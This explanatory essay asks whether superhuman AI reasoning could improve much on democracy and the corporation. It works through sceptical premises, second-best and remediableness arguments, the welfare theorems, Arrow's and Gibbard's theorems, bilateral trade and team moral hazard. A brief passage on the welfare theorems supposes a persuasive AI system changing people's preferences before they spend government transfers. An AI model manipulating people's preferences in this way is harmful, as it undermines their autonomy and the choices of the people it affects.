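# Could superhuman reasoning improve much on democracy and the corporation?

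## The claim and the argument behind it

Most rich countries govern themselves through elected parliaments and produce most of what they consume through companies. Both are sets of rules that people wrote and could change. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied how such rules work and how to improve them, and progress in AI raises a new question. If a reasoner better than any human expert were asked to redesign a country's parliament or write a new company's charter, how much better could the result be than the parliaments and companies that exist now?

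Some scholars in these fields argue that superhuman reasoning could not improve much on democracy and the corporation. Most of them grant, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will become extremely capable. They hold that any designer faces limits that intelligence cannot overcome, that long competition has already eliminated the bad designs, and that the remaining obstacles are local knowledge and politics. Others reply that present institutions fall well short of what people could achieve, or that these institutions are suited to human limits that AI removes.

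In *Reimagining Democracy*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) imagines a group of people who land on an alien planet, with no inherited laws or special interests to protect, and have to form a government. He doubts that they would choose the systems now in use, because modern representative democracy was the best that people could invent with eighteenth-century technology, when travel and communication were hard. He ran three annual workshops on the problem, each with about fifty people. They produced many candidate designs but no answer, which did not surprise him. The thought experiment leaves out sitting legislators who would lose their seats and pensioners who fear for their pensions, so a design that suits the settlers might still be impossible to adopt in France or Virginia.

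### Institutions and reasoners

An institution is a lasting set of rules that determines who may decide what, and what follows from each choice. Election laws and company charters are examples. A policy is a single decision that someone makes under such rules. This month's interest rate is a policy, while the statute that lets a central bank set the rate is part of an institution.

An institution's design is its rules, and its operation is how well people or machines carry them out. Two of Schneier's examples show the difference. If a city lets an AI system time its traffic lights, cars move faster and the city council keeps all its powers, so only the operation improves. If a legislature gave an AI system the authority to set taxes, the design would change, because the power to decide would move to the AI system.

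Superhuman reasoning here means analysis and planning better than the best human experts can do, with no added power to command people or resources. Added power is excluded because an AI system that controlled an army could impose any constitution it liked, and its success wouldn't show that the constitution was well designed. In a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl applied the related word "superintelligence" more broadly, to corporations, democracies and religions, since all of them can do things that no human can do alone. On that usage a parliament is already a superhuman reasoner, and this report's question loses its meaning. But sceptics can use Weyl's point, because an AI designer would have to improve on the accumulated work of everyone who has amended the rules so far, which is harder than outperforming a single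 lawyer.

Reasoning at this level is no longer remote. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. It was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In AI research, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

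Mathematics is a favourable case for superhuman reasoning, though, because proofs can be checked quickly. Proof-checking software let independent experts confirm the Riemann proof within a day, but the faults of an election law may show only after parties have campaigned under it for years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) raised the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and code.

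### Three kinds of improvement

People who argue about AI and government often have different improvements in mind, and some of the disagreement disappears once they say which.

One kind is a new design, a set of rules that nobody has yet used at scale. In *Futarchy*, the economist Hanson proposed a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators in a betting market indicate which policies they expect to raise it. Schneier's workshops discussed "liquid democracy", which does away with elections. Every citizen has a vote and may assign it to anyone else, who may then cast it or pass it on. In the purer versions, citizens can move their votes at any time, so vote counts might change every day.

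Another kind of improvement is to operate an existing design better. Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, gave an example in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast. He went through the COVID-19 pandemic stage by stage and named the points at which trustworthy AI advisers would have changed a decision. For instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An adviser whom the country's leaders trusted would have pressed them to overrule the agency. None of this needs a new constitution, because the president, the agencies and the voters would keep their existing powers and use them better.

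The remaining kind is spread, in which a place adopts a design that already works elsewhere. For example, the political scientist Fukuyama points out in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* that people already know what a good municipal drinking water system looks like, yet many cities in poor countries still don't have one. Hanson attributes much of the difference in wealth between nations to harmful policies, and thinks natural resources and human abilities explain less than half of it. If that is right, a poor country could become far richer by copying policies that already work elsewhere.

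Some proposals fall between these kinds because adopting them would involve both copying and inventing. Sortition, the choice of officials by lot, would be a radical change for most legislatures, but the ancient Greeks and some cities of Renaissance Italy filled major offices that way. Several countries, mostly in Europe, now bring together randomly chosen citizens to decide policy on complex issues.

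The line between an institution's design and its operation can also move. Schneier calls representative government a "hack" to get around technological limits, because citizens could not all travel to the capital and so sent someone. If Schneier is right, making an institution easier to run can make a different design workable. If every citizen had an AI delegate to read bills, a country might have less need of a representative for each district.

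Still, the distinction between an institution's design and its operation matters. A well-managed pandemic would not be evidence that parliaments are badly designed, and someone who expects nothing from new designs can, without contradiction, expect a great deal from better operation.

### The five premises

The sceptical claim is mainly about new designs, although parts of the case for it also reach the spread of old ones. In full, the argument needs five premises:

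1. Conflicting interests and private information cap what any designer can achieve.
2. Long competition has brought surviving designs close to that cap.
3. What is missing is local knowledge and trial, not reasoning.
4. Where people already know of better designs, interests and distrust block them.
5. The conditions that make present designs good will last once AI is powerful.

This is a reconstruction. Different authors defend different premises, and some people who accept one or two of them reject the conclusion.

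Premise 1 starts from the designer's position: the people who will live under the rules know things the designer doesn't, and they want different things. For example, a department head knows how much money the department really needs, but has a reason to exaggerate if the answer decides next year's budget. Rules can reward honesty, but the reward uses resources, and when people's aims truly conflict, someone has to lose. A more intelligent designer would still face people with the same private information and the same conflicts.

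A cap on how good institutions can be doesn't show how close existing ones are to it. They might be at 95 percent of what is possible or at 20. Premise 2 gives a reason to think they are close. Countries and companies with bad rules grow poor, lose wars, go bankrupt or copy their neighbours, so the designs that have survived centuries of this should be good. The Soviet Union is a standard example of a design that failed. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, write in *Liberalism Forever* that it struggled to put labour and capital to their most valuable uses, and that its economy stagnated and collapsed. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that there is little left for a superhuman designer to find, but neither implies this alone.

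Premises 3 and 4 are fallbacks in case competition has worked badly and much better designs exist. Under premise 3, thinking alone would not find those designs, because some of the relevant facts are known only to particular people and others do not exist until somebody tries the design. Fukuyama makes this point about manufactured products, whose designers have always had to try an idea, fail and modify it. Under premise 4, finding a better design would not be enough. In Fukuyama's example of cities short of water, residents do not want to pay more for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and armed "water mafias" profit from the shortage. An AI system might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

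These four premises describe a world of human voters, workers and officials, and premise 5 extends them to a world with powerful AI. Premise 5 needs its own argument because some present rules depend on human limits. For example, one person, one vote works partly because raising a new voter takes many years and parents have little control over how their children will vote, and neither would be true of AI voters.

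The sceptical claim follows from premise 5 combined with at least one of premise 3, premise 4, or premises 1 and 2 together. This makes it harder to refute than it first looks. A critic who shows that voting rules are far from the best possible weakens premise 2 but still has to answer the arguments about local knowledge and politics. If premises 1 and 2 hold, today's parliaments and companies are about as good as such institutions can get, whereas if only premise 4 holds, better ones are possible but people are stuck with the ones they have.

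### Who defends what

Goldstein and Salib give the fullest defence of premise 5, arguing that markets under democratic government will remain the best institutions through the arrival of transformative AI and the settlement of space. Fukuyama relies on premises 3 and 4. He thinks the binding constraints on economic growth are material and political, rather than a shortage of intelligence. None of these authors wants to leave everything as it is. Goldstein and Salib deny that they are arguing for complacency, and they expect liberal institutions to need updating, "perhaps radically".

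On the other side, Shulman argues in his interview that government could become much better, because journalists, officials and voters all do cognitive work, the kind that AI changes most. The political economist Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, thinks AI can make institutions more responsive than any built in over 2,000 years of experiments with democracy, though he concedes that no amount of intelligence will remove conflicts of values. Schneier warns that a society that only ever makes small reforms may get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Hanson, in the Overcoming Bias post *Needed*, holds that large social gains are still available from better institutions, many of which academics have already worked out on paper. The podcaster Patel, in *What fully automated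 firms will look like*, argues that companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems would differ in kind from today's, because they could copy their best staff and merge what the copies learn. He is only 25 percent sure that this picture is roughly right.

The two camps overlap more than this grouping suggests. Hanson complains that hardly any organisation will do the slow work of adapting a promising design to a messy real setting, which is close to premise 3. He also thinks that people follow politics more to feel part of a tribe than to get good policy, which is a version of premise 4. But he disagrees with Fukuyama about how much would be gained if somebody did the adapting. Shulman's pandemic example is almost entirely about better operation, so all of it could come true without contradicting premises 1 and 2. Schneier, Hanson and Patel emphasise new designs, so they are the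 critics the sceptics most need to answer.

Premises 2 and 4 of the sceptical case are also in tension. If vested interests can keep out better designs that people already know of, as premise 4 says, then competition has not selected the better designs, as premise 2 requires. A sceptic can reconcile the two by counting the difficulty of overcoming resistance as a drawback of the new design. A water system that no coalition in the city will accept is then no better than the one the city has. Whether this is fair, or makes the claim true by definition, depends on what it means to call an institution close to the best possible.

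## What it means for an institution to be near-optimal

"Optimal" has several meanings in this debate, and an institution can be optimal in one sense and poor in another. To see the difference, suppose a government divides a fixed budget between a health department and a transport department, and only the head of each department knows how much good the money would do there.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This standard rules out waste but doesn't limit how unequal the shares can be. If a budget is divided between health and transport, giving all of it to transport is Pareto efficient as long as transport can use every pound, because any money for health would have to come from transport. A fair split that wasted a little on paperwork would not be efficient, though nearly everyone would prefer it.

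Ranking efficient outcomes requires a measure of how good each one is overall, such as the total benefit to the public. The first-best is the highest score that a designer could reach if they knew everything and could command everyone. If that score is 100, the best rules anyone could write might score only 85, because a real finance minister has to rely on department heads who exaggerate, and keeping them honest costs money. This lower score is the second-best, the highest possible when people hold private information and follow their own interests. If the present rules score 80, new rules could gain at most 5 of the 20 points that separate them from the first-best. Premises 1 and 2 of the sceptical argument together amount to the claim that parliaments and companies are in roughly this position.

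Economists also use "second best" for a different idea. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* traces it to Lipsey and Lancaster, who argued in 1956 that when a market departs from the conditions for efficiency in two or more ways, correcting one of them may not help. For example, a monopolist that pollutes also restricts its output, so breaking up the monopoly could increase pollution. For the same reason, reform by small steps can get stuck at the local optimum that Schneier warns about. The budget rules might score 80 now and 78 under any amendment anyone has tried, while a completely different procedure would score 85.

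The remaining sense accounts for the difficulty of switching from one set of rules to another. A flaw is remediable when someone can describe a better arrangement and put it in place with a net gain. If moving from 80 to 85 required enough retraining and political conflict to cancel the gain, the budget rules would have room for improvement but no remediable flaw. Sceptics sometimes confuse the claim that a switch isn't worth making with the claim that no much better design exists. Political resistance to a new design is a reason to believe the first claim, but a much better design could still exist.

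### Real institutions and imagined ones

Critics often measure institutions against the first-best. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Demsetz (1969) called this the "nirvana approach". Analysts who take it look for discrepancies between the ideal and the real and, when they find some, conclude that the real is inefficient (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He thought this approach was prone to three fallacies: the grass is greener (assuming the alternative has no faults of its own), the free lunch (assuming it costs nothing), and people could be different (assuming the people in it will behave better than people do now). Demsetz wanted analysts to compare existing arrangements with other real ones. They could still use an ideal as a standard if they measured every candidate against it and chose the one that came closest.

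The economist Pigou gave this warning before Demsetz did. In a 1912 passage quoted by Fabella and Fabella (2016) in *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*, he objected to contrasting flawed private enterprise with the best arrangements that economists could imagine, since no government would attain that ideal or even wholeheartedly pursue it. The philosopher Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, similarly argues that critics of capitalism have to name a problem that other feasible systems don't share, or else they are only complaining about the human condition. Heath recognises that this leaves open what counts as feasible.

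Defenders of existing institutions can commit the nirvana fallacy too. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of it. Two years before he warned of the fallacy, Demsetz had published a defence of private property that was presented as a comparison of institutions but, in Cole's view, analysed only one. Someone who compares an idealised parliament with a realistic, flawed AI design would make the same mistake.

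In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson describes a test for comparing an institution with real alternatives, which he calls the remediableness criterion. Analysts should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and implement it with an expected net gain. That gain must account for the cost of the changeover and for the alternative's own transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing agreements. Williamson was reacting to policy analysis that counted every friction in private markets and assumed that government had none.

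Under this test, the verdict depends on who would carry out the change. Suppose new rules would bring 50 more in benefits over their lifetime than the old ones. If the changeover costs 60, the old rules pass. If a more competent government could do it for 40, the same rules fail. Fabella and Fabella build this into their definitions, whereas in the textbook view a market that fails does so everywhere, "whether in Djibouti or Berlin". They call a market a "proto-failure" if some technically feasible outcome would be better, and a "market failure" only if the state in question can correct it at a net gain. A proto-failure that a weak state can't correct counts as efficient for the time being. By the same logic, an AI system that lowered the cost of reform could make an efficient institution inefficient, even if the institution's rules stayed the same.

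Williamson also allowed critics to rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are "unfair". He thought money a company has already sunk into the old arrangement may justify a delay, but predatory behaviour does not. This partly settles whether sceptics may count resistance to a new design as one of its drawbacks. In Fukuyama's cities without good water systems, the armed gangs that profit from the shortage look like an unfair obstacle, so their resistance wouldn't make the present system efficient. The resistance of residents who don't want to pay more is harder to dismiss. Deciding which obstacles are fair is a moral judgement, so it can't be settled with data on costs.

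### When every survivor passes

The main objection to the remediableness test is that almost any existing institution can pass it. The economist Boudreaux recalls hearing George Stigler, a Nobel laureate, defend US support for sugar farmers on these grounds. Sugar farmers are a powerful lobby, but consumers could in principle pay them to give up their subsidies. Stigler argued that this must cost more than it is worth, because otherwise consumers would already have done it. His only evidence was that nobody had made the change, which is true of every existing institution.

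Williamson admitted that people could invoke some transaction cost to explain any condition after the fact, and that the concept had acquired a "well deserved bad name". He answered that a cost matters only if it differs between the alternatives, and that the theory has to make predictions that can fail. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 tests, and the results broadly supported the theory. But its central prediction is about which transactions companies handle in-house and which they leave to the market, so this strong record is little evidence on whether a voting rule is close to the best possible. Williamson also sometimes put the burden of proof heavily on the critic. In *Transaction cost economics* (2009), an overview for students, he writes that until someone shows that a better alternative is feasible, social scientists need to "come to terms with, rather than denounce," outcomes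 that persist because of earlier events.

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), the legal scholar Calabresi argued that every society is always Pareto efficient, given its transaction costs. If a change would help someone and hurt nobody, nobody would have a reason to object, so people would already have made it. If they haven't, then either somebody expects to lose, or people don't know about the change, or they can't organise it. Calabresi counted all of these obstacles as transaction costs and held that they are real costs. Nobody calls a country inefficient for lacking an engine that hasn't been invented, and he argued that nobody should call it inefficient for lacking knowledge or organisation either.

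Calabresi concluded that Pareto efficiency is useless as a guide to reform, and that people have to argue openly about who should gain and lose and which innovations to pursue. In his sense, the Soviet economy of 1980 was as efficient as Switzerland's, so showing that today's parliaments are efficient in that sense doesn't support scepticism about improving them. He also counted limits of knowledge and rationality as transaction costs, and a superhuman reasoner might reduce those limits. An institution can therefore be efficient given what people know now and still have a great deal to gain from better knowledge.

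A looser standard, named after the economists Kaldor and Hicks, counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Calabresi objected that when they don't, calling the change an improvement requires a judgement about how much each side's gains and losses matter. He is right, and since nearly every reform of a parliament or a company has losers, estimates of how much these institutions could improve also require such judgements.

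### What the welfare theorems prove

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics are the closest thing economists have to a proof that an institution is optimal, and they play a large part in Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets.

The first theorem is that a competitive market equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, that there is a market for everything people care about, that trades have no side effects on outsiders, and that people always want a little more of something. To prove it, suppose another allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the new bundle at market prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as they have to spend. In total, the new allocation costs more than all the economy's resources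 are worth, so it isn't feasible.

The second theorem is that markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. It needs further conditions, mainly convexity, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and producers don't become more efficient just by getting bigger. The transfers must also be lump-sum, meaning people can't change what they pay or receive by working less or hiding income.

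Fabella and Fabella point out that the theorems also assume that enforcing property rights, trading, and overcoming resistance to redistribution cost nothing. Later economists asked what a government could achieve if it lacked the same information that private traders lack. For instance, it may be unable to improve a used-car market if it can't tell good cars from bad ones either. Economists call such a market "constrained" Pareto efficient, which is close to the second-best. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that some taxes could restore efficiency, but setting them may require private information that the government can't get.

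Goldstein and Salib concede that the conditions never hold perfectly, but they use the theorems to argue that a superintelligent central planner might not beat the market. They imagine that the planner already has all the information it needs and that nothing is left to invent. Without market failures, they argue, this planner could not, even in principle, produce a better outcome than a market combined with lump-sum transfers. At best it could reach the same outcome more cheaply. This argument compares a perfect planner with a perfect market, so we can learn little from it about real ones. Goldstein and Salib seem aware of this, because they treat market failure as the crucial question and ask whether monopoly, side effects on outsiders, transaction costs and neglect of the future will get worse. They expect transaction costs to fall as AI makes it cheaper to verify quality and detect fraud.

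The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Goldstein. The theorems do not show that markets maximise social welfare, he wrote, though many people believe they do. An outcome that is great for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto efficient. Ord allowed that Goldstein's assumptions might exclude that extreme, if everyone ended up at least as well off as now. But a world in which billions stay as poor as they are today would still be consistent with the first theorem. The second theorem covers the best outcome, but reaching it may require a massive transfer, which would then account for most of the improvement.

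Goldstein replied that he wasn't sure they disagreed. He accepted that transfers are important and that he had not emphasised them enough. He suggested that the arrival of superintelligence may not require a new set of institutions. In his view, markets, the prevention of market failure, and redistribution through taxes might be enough, and present political institutions might scale up as the economy grows. He acknowledged that this could be wrong, but thought it was a better starting point than designing institutions from scratch.

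That is a reasonable place to start, but it makes the argument depend much less on the theorems. If the outcome depends mostly on transfers, then it depends on how well legislatures and tax authorities would make them, which the theorems don't cover.

There is also some doubt about whether the second theorem would hold in an economy with very capable AI systems. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists seven conditions that the standard proof would need there. One is a version of the old convexity condition. The others are mostly things that earlier economists could take for granted:

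- It is settled whose welfare counts, including which AI systems, if any.
- Rights that money can't replace have legal protection.
- If an AI system's preferences vary with context, there is a stable rule for which of them count.
- Nobody manipulates other people's preferences between the transfer and the trading.
- Rules or prices cover AI systems that copy or rewrite themselves, unless this makes no difference to the outcome.
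- The authorities can verify that the result is the one they intended.

The manipulation condition shows how the proof can break down. Suppose the government works out how much money a group of people needs, given what they want, and pays it. Before they spend it, a persuasive AI system changes what they want. The prices and transfers were right for the old preferences, so people may now choose something quite different from what the government planned. Perrier recovers the classical theorem when all the extra complications are absent. His result applies only to the standard method of proof, so another method might still work, and it does not show that markets would perform badly if a condition failed. But if he is right, we cannot assume that the second theorem will hold in an economy with powerful AI.

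### The choice of measure

Even if people knew exactly what each institution would deliver, they could disagree about which is best because they use different measures. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine two strategies. In the illiberal one, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20 percent chance of success and, if it succeeds, achieves 50 percent of the physically possible value. The liberal strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to achieve 45 percent.

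If failure is worth nothing, the illiberal strategy has an expected value of 0.2 × 50, or 10 percent, against 45 percent for the liberal one. The coup would need a 90 percent chance of success to match that. But if strategies are ranked only by their chance of reaching 50 percent, the coup comes out ahead, because it has a 20 percent chance and the liberal strategy has none. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which strategy follows from MacAskill's view. They use expected value themselves, which seems right to me only in the sense that, under a threshold rule, 49 percent of all possible value counts as no better than nothing.

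They add that liberalism might achieve only 10 percent of what is physically possible and still be optimal in their view, if no other institutions would achieve even that much. This compares liberalism with real alternatives, as Demsetz recommended. Whether a superhuman designer could obtain any of the other 90 percent depends on why it is out of reach. Better reasoning might help if nobody has yet thought of the right institutions, but it won't if the obstacles are conflicting interests and private information.

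### Evidence that would count

An institution's survival is weak evidence that it has little room for improvement, since Stigler's reasoning would count every survivor as efficient. Better evidence would start from a stated measure and an estimate of the second-best that doesn't depend on how the institution performs. For simple auctions, theorists can calculate the most that any rules could achieve, given what the bidders know and want. If real auctions reach 95 percent of that, little is left to gain. A parliament is far too complicated for this kind of calculation, so the evidence has to be less direct.

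A wide search that found nothing better would be good evidence that an institution is near-optimal. Human or AI designers would have to test very different rules on real people with something at stake, because the failure of small changes shows only that the institution is at a local optimum. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. If countries with very different constitutions do equally well, they may all be close to the second-best or all equally far below it. A large gap between otherwise similar countries is more informative if their institutions explain it, because it shows that the worse performer could improve.

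Showing that a flaw is not remediable takes a different kind of evidence, an estimate of how expensive and difficult the change would be. That estimate can't be inferred from the fact that nobody has made the change. Past reforms can help, since they show how much governments paid to compensate the losers and how long the new rules took to work. The estimate can also be tested, because if the change becomes much cheaper and easier, reforms that were previously not worthwhile should start to go through.

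## Limits that bind any reasoner

Premise 1 of the sceptical case is that conflicting interests and private information limit what any designer can achieve. Its best support comes from four theorems about mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction or a vote, that turn what participants report or do into an outcome. Each theorem covers every mechanism of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, so even a cleverer designer can't find an exception. A designer can avoid the limit only by giving up something the theorem requires of a good mechanism or by changing the circumstances it assumes.

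### Combining rankings

Suppose a council has money for one project, and its three members rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | road | school |
| Ben | road | school | park |
| Cleo | school | park | road |

Ana and Cleo prefer the park to the road, Ana and Ben prefer the road to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the park. Whichever project the council picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

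Majority voting on pairs is one example of a social choice rule, a mechanism that turns many people's preferences into one collective decision. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He laid down conditions that look modest one at a time. The modern version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), has five:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. With three voters, three options and ties allowed, there are 2,197 combinations.
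- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

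Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

Independence requires a rule to decide each pair of options separately, using only who prefers which. In the council, every pair divides the members two against one. Letting two people outvote one produces the cycle, and letting one outvote two produces the same cycle in reverse. The rule therefore has to treat some people or some options specially, which concentrates power.

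To see how, suppose three groups of voters hold the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo, and that Ana's and Ben's groups can together impose any preference they share. Both prefer the road to the school, so the road ranks above the school. If the park ranks above the school, Ana's group has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers the school to the park. If the park doesn't rank above the school, the road ranks above the park, and Ben's group has prevailed alone. Either way, part of the coalition can win a comparison against everybody else, and a similar argument extends its power to all the other pairs. The weak Pareto condition makes the whole electorate a coalition that can impose any preference its members share. Splitting that coalition repeatedly in this way eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

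Economists are still finding new proofs of Arrow's theorem. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives one that doesn't use coalitions. It shows how, if a rule meets the independence condition and has no dictator, to rearrange some set of ballots until every voter prefers the option that the group ranks last to the one it ranks first. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthened the theorem by showing that a rule that meets the other four conditions will, for some ballots, produce a cycle through all the options. That is worse than a cycle among three of them, which might leave a fourth option that beats the rest.

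Arrow called his conditions value judgements, so a designer must choose which to sacrifice, and people can disagree about that choice without anyone having made a mistake in reasoning. Some scholars, following the political scientist William Riker, go further and conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but the sceptical argument doesn't require that conclusion.

### Reasons to vote dishonestly

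Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but voters can lie about them. A Borda count with four candidates gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of the ballot, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to critics of this flaw that he intended his scheme for honest people.

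Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that the problem is general, as did the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, has no dictator and can produce at least three outcomes, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version covers any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome, not just ballots that rank candidates. Except in trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee that everyone always has a best action that doesn't depend on what others do.

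Using chance can remove the incentive to lie, but in an unattractive way. If the council drew one member's ballot at random and built that member's favourite project, nobody would gain by lying. But any rule that uses chance, gives nobody a reason to lie, and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other must choose one member by lottery and let that member decide.

Like Arrow's theorem, this one is an existence result. It proves that for some set of ballots a voter can gain by lying, but not that such ballots are common or that the lie does much harm. Evidence from elections is needed to determine how often real voting rules go wrong.

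### A buyer and a seller

The most important result for markets is about one seller with one object and one possible buyer. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) assumed that each side knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, that either may walk away, and that no outsider adds money. They proved that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, and any value in them can occur, no mechanism can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

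Take a used car that is worth somewhere between £0 and £1,000 to each of them, with every amount equally likely. Count £1,000 as 1, and call the buyer's value *v* and the seller's *c*. A designer who knew both would arrange a sale whenever *v* is higher than *c*. The gap between the values, *d* = *v* − *c*, has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the expected gain is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6,

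or about £167. This is the first-best.

A real designer has to rely on what the two people report. A buyer who values the car highly can pretend to value it less, so the rules must give that buyer a good enough deal to make honesty worthwhile. In this example, the concession to buyers averages 1 − *v* per sale and the matching concession to sellers averages *c*, for a total of 1 − (*v* − *c*). A sale creates only *v* − *c* to cover both, so the gap between the values has to average at least 1/2 across all sales. If the car is sold whenever *v* is higher than *c*, the gap averages only 1/3, which is too small to cover the concessions.

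The best mechanism gives up the least valuable sales. If it allows only those with a gap of at least *t*, the average gap is (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *t* is 1/4. The expected gain is then

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64,

or about £141. This is the second-best, and it is 84 percent of the first-best. The mechanism loses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but only 16 percent of the gains, because little was at stake in the sales it loses.

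A simple game can reach this cap. Buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy, a seller who values the car at *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the car is worth £300 to the seller and £500 to the buyer, the seller asks for £450, the buyer offers about £417, and they miss a gain of £200. Even a superhuman designer could not find rules that rescue this sale without losing others, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show using the revelation principle. Given any game, however elaborate, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then play the game for them exactly as they would have played it. Anyone with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had a reason to play differently in the original game. So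 the designer only needs to search among mechanisms in which neither side gains by lying, and the best of those yields 9/64.

A subsidy would solve the problem, but in this example it has to average at least 1/6, which is as much as the total gains from trade.

Private information hinders more than used-car sales. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats it as a fundamental transaction cost in settings such as patent negotiations, labour contracts and international agreements. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extends the theorem to bargaining over how much to trade. For a class of preferences in which each side's private information is uniformly distributed, even the most efficient mechanism is biased towards the status quo. If political bargaining is similar, some worthwhile reforms would fail even under the best possible negotiating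 procedure.

### Ten partners

Companies have the same kind of problem internally. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) models a team whose members see its total output but not one another's effort.

Suppose ten partners share their output equally, and the output is the sum of their efforts. Effort *e* burdens a partner with time and trouble equivalent to *e*²/2 units of output. An extra unit of effort always adds one unit of output, so each partner should work until the extra burden is also one, at *e* = 1. The team then produces 10 with a total burden of 5, leaving a surplus of 5. But each partner keeps only a tenth of what their extra work produces, so they stop at *e* = 1/10. Output is 1, the total burden is 0.05 and the surplus is 0.95, which is 19 percent of the possible surplus. That share would be 75 percent with two partners and about 2 percent with a hundred.

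Unequal shares or bonuses don't solve this. Holmstrom proved that if the partners always divide the whole output among themselves, no formula makes full effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. Suppose output comes in 0.01 below target. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter whoever did, which is about 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total for ten partners. But output fell by only 0.01, so partners who divide all of it can't lose more than that in total.

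The solution is to let some of the money go to someone outside the team. Suppose each partner gets 0.6 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. Full effort costs 0.5, so as long as the others work, each partner gains 0.1 by working and nothing by slacking. The partners receive 6 of the 10 units they produce. The outsider must take the other 4, and must take the whole output if the team misses its target, because partners who kept the money would be tempted to share it out anyway. An investor could pay 4 in advance for this right, so the partners need not end up poorer.

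Holmstrom concluded that companies which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. Outside shareholders are useful even to a company that doesn't need their capital, because they make it possible to punish the whole team at once.

The bonus scheme also has weaknesses. An owner who gets 4 when the team succeeds and 9.9 when it just misses would prefer a near miss. If the partners all expect one another to slack, nobody works, because one person can't reach the target alone. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that the scheme does not generally work when members dislike risk. In that case, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when output is low, can sometimes restore full effort without an outsider, since the money stays in the team.

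### How far below the cap

Premise 1 is true in the sense that these caps exist. But Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems don't measure how good a rule is, so they can't show how close present institutions are to the caps. The ten partners, for example, are far below theirs. Equal sharing gives them 19 percent, but different rules could in theory give them nearly 100 percent, even with the same people and with effort still hidden.

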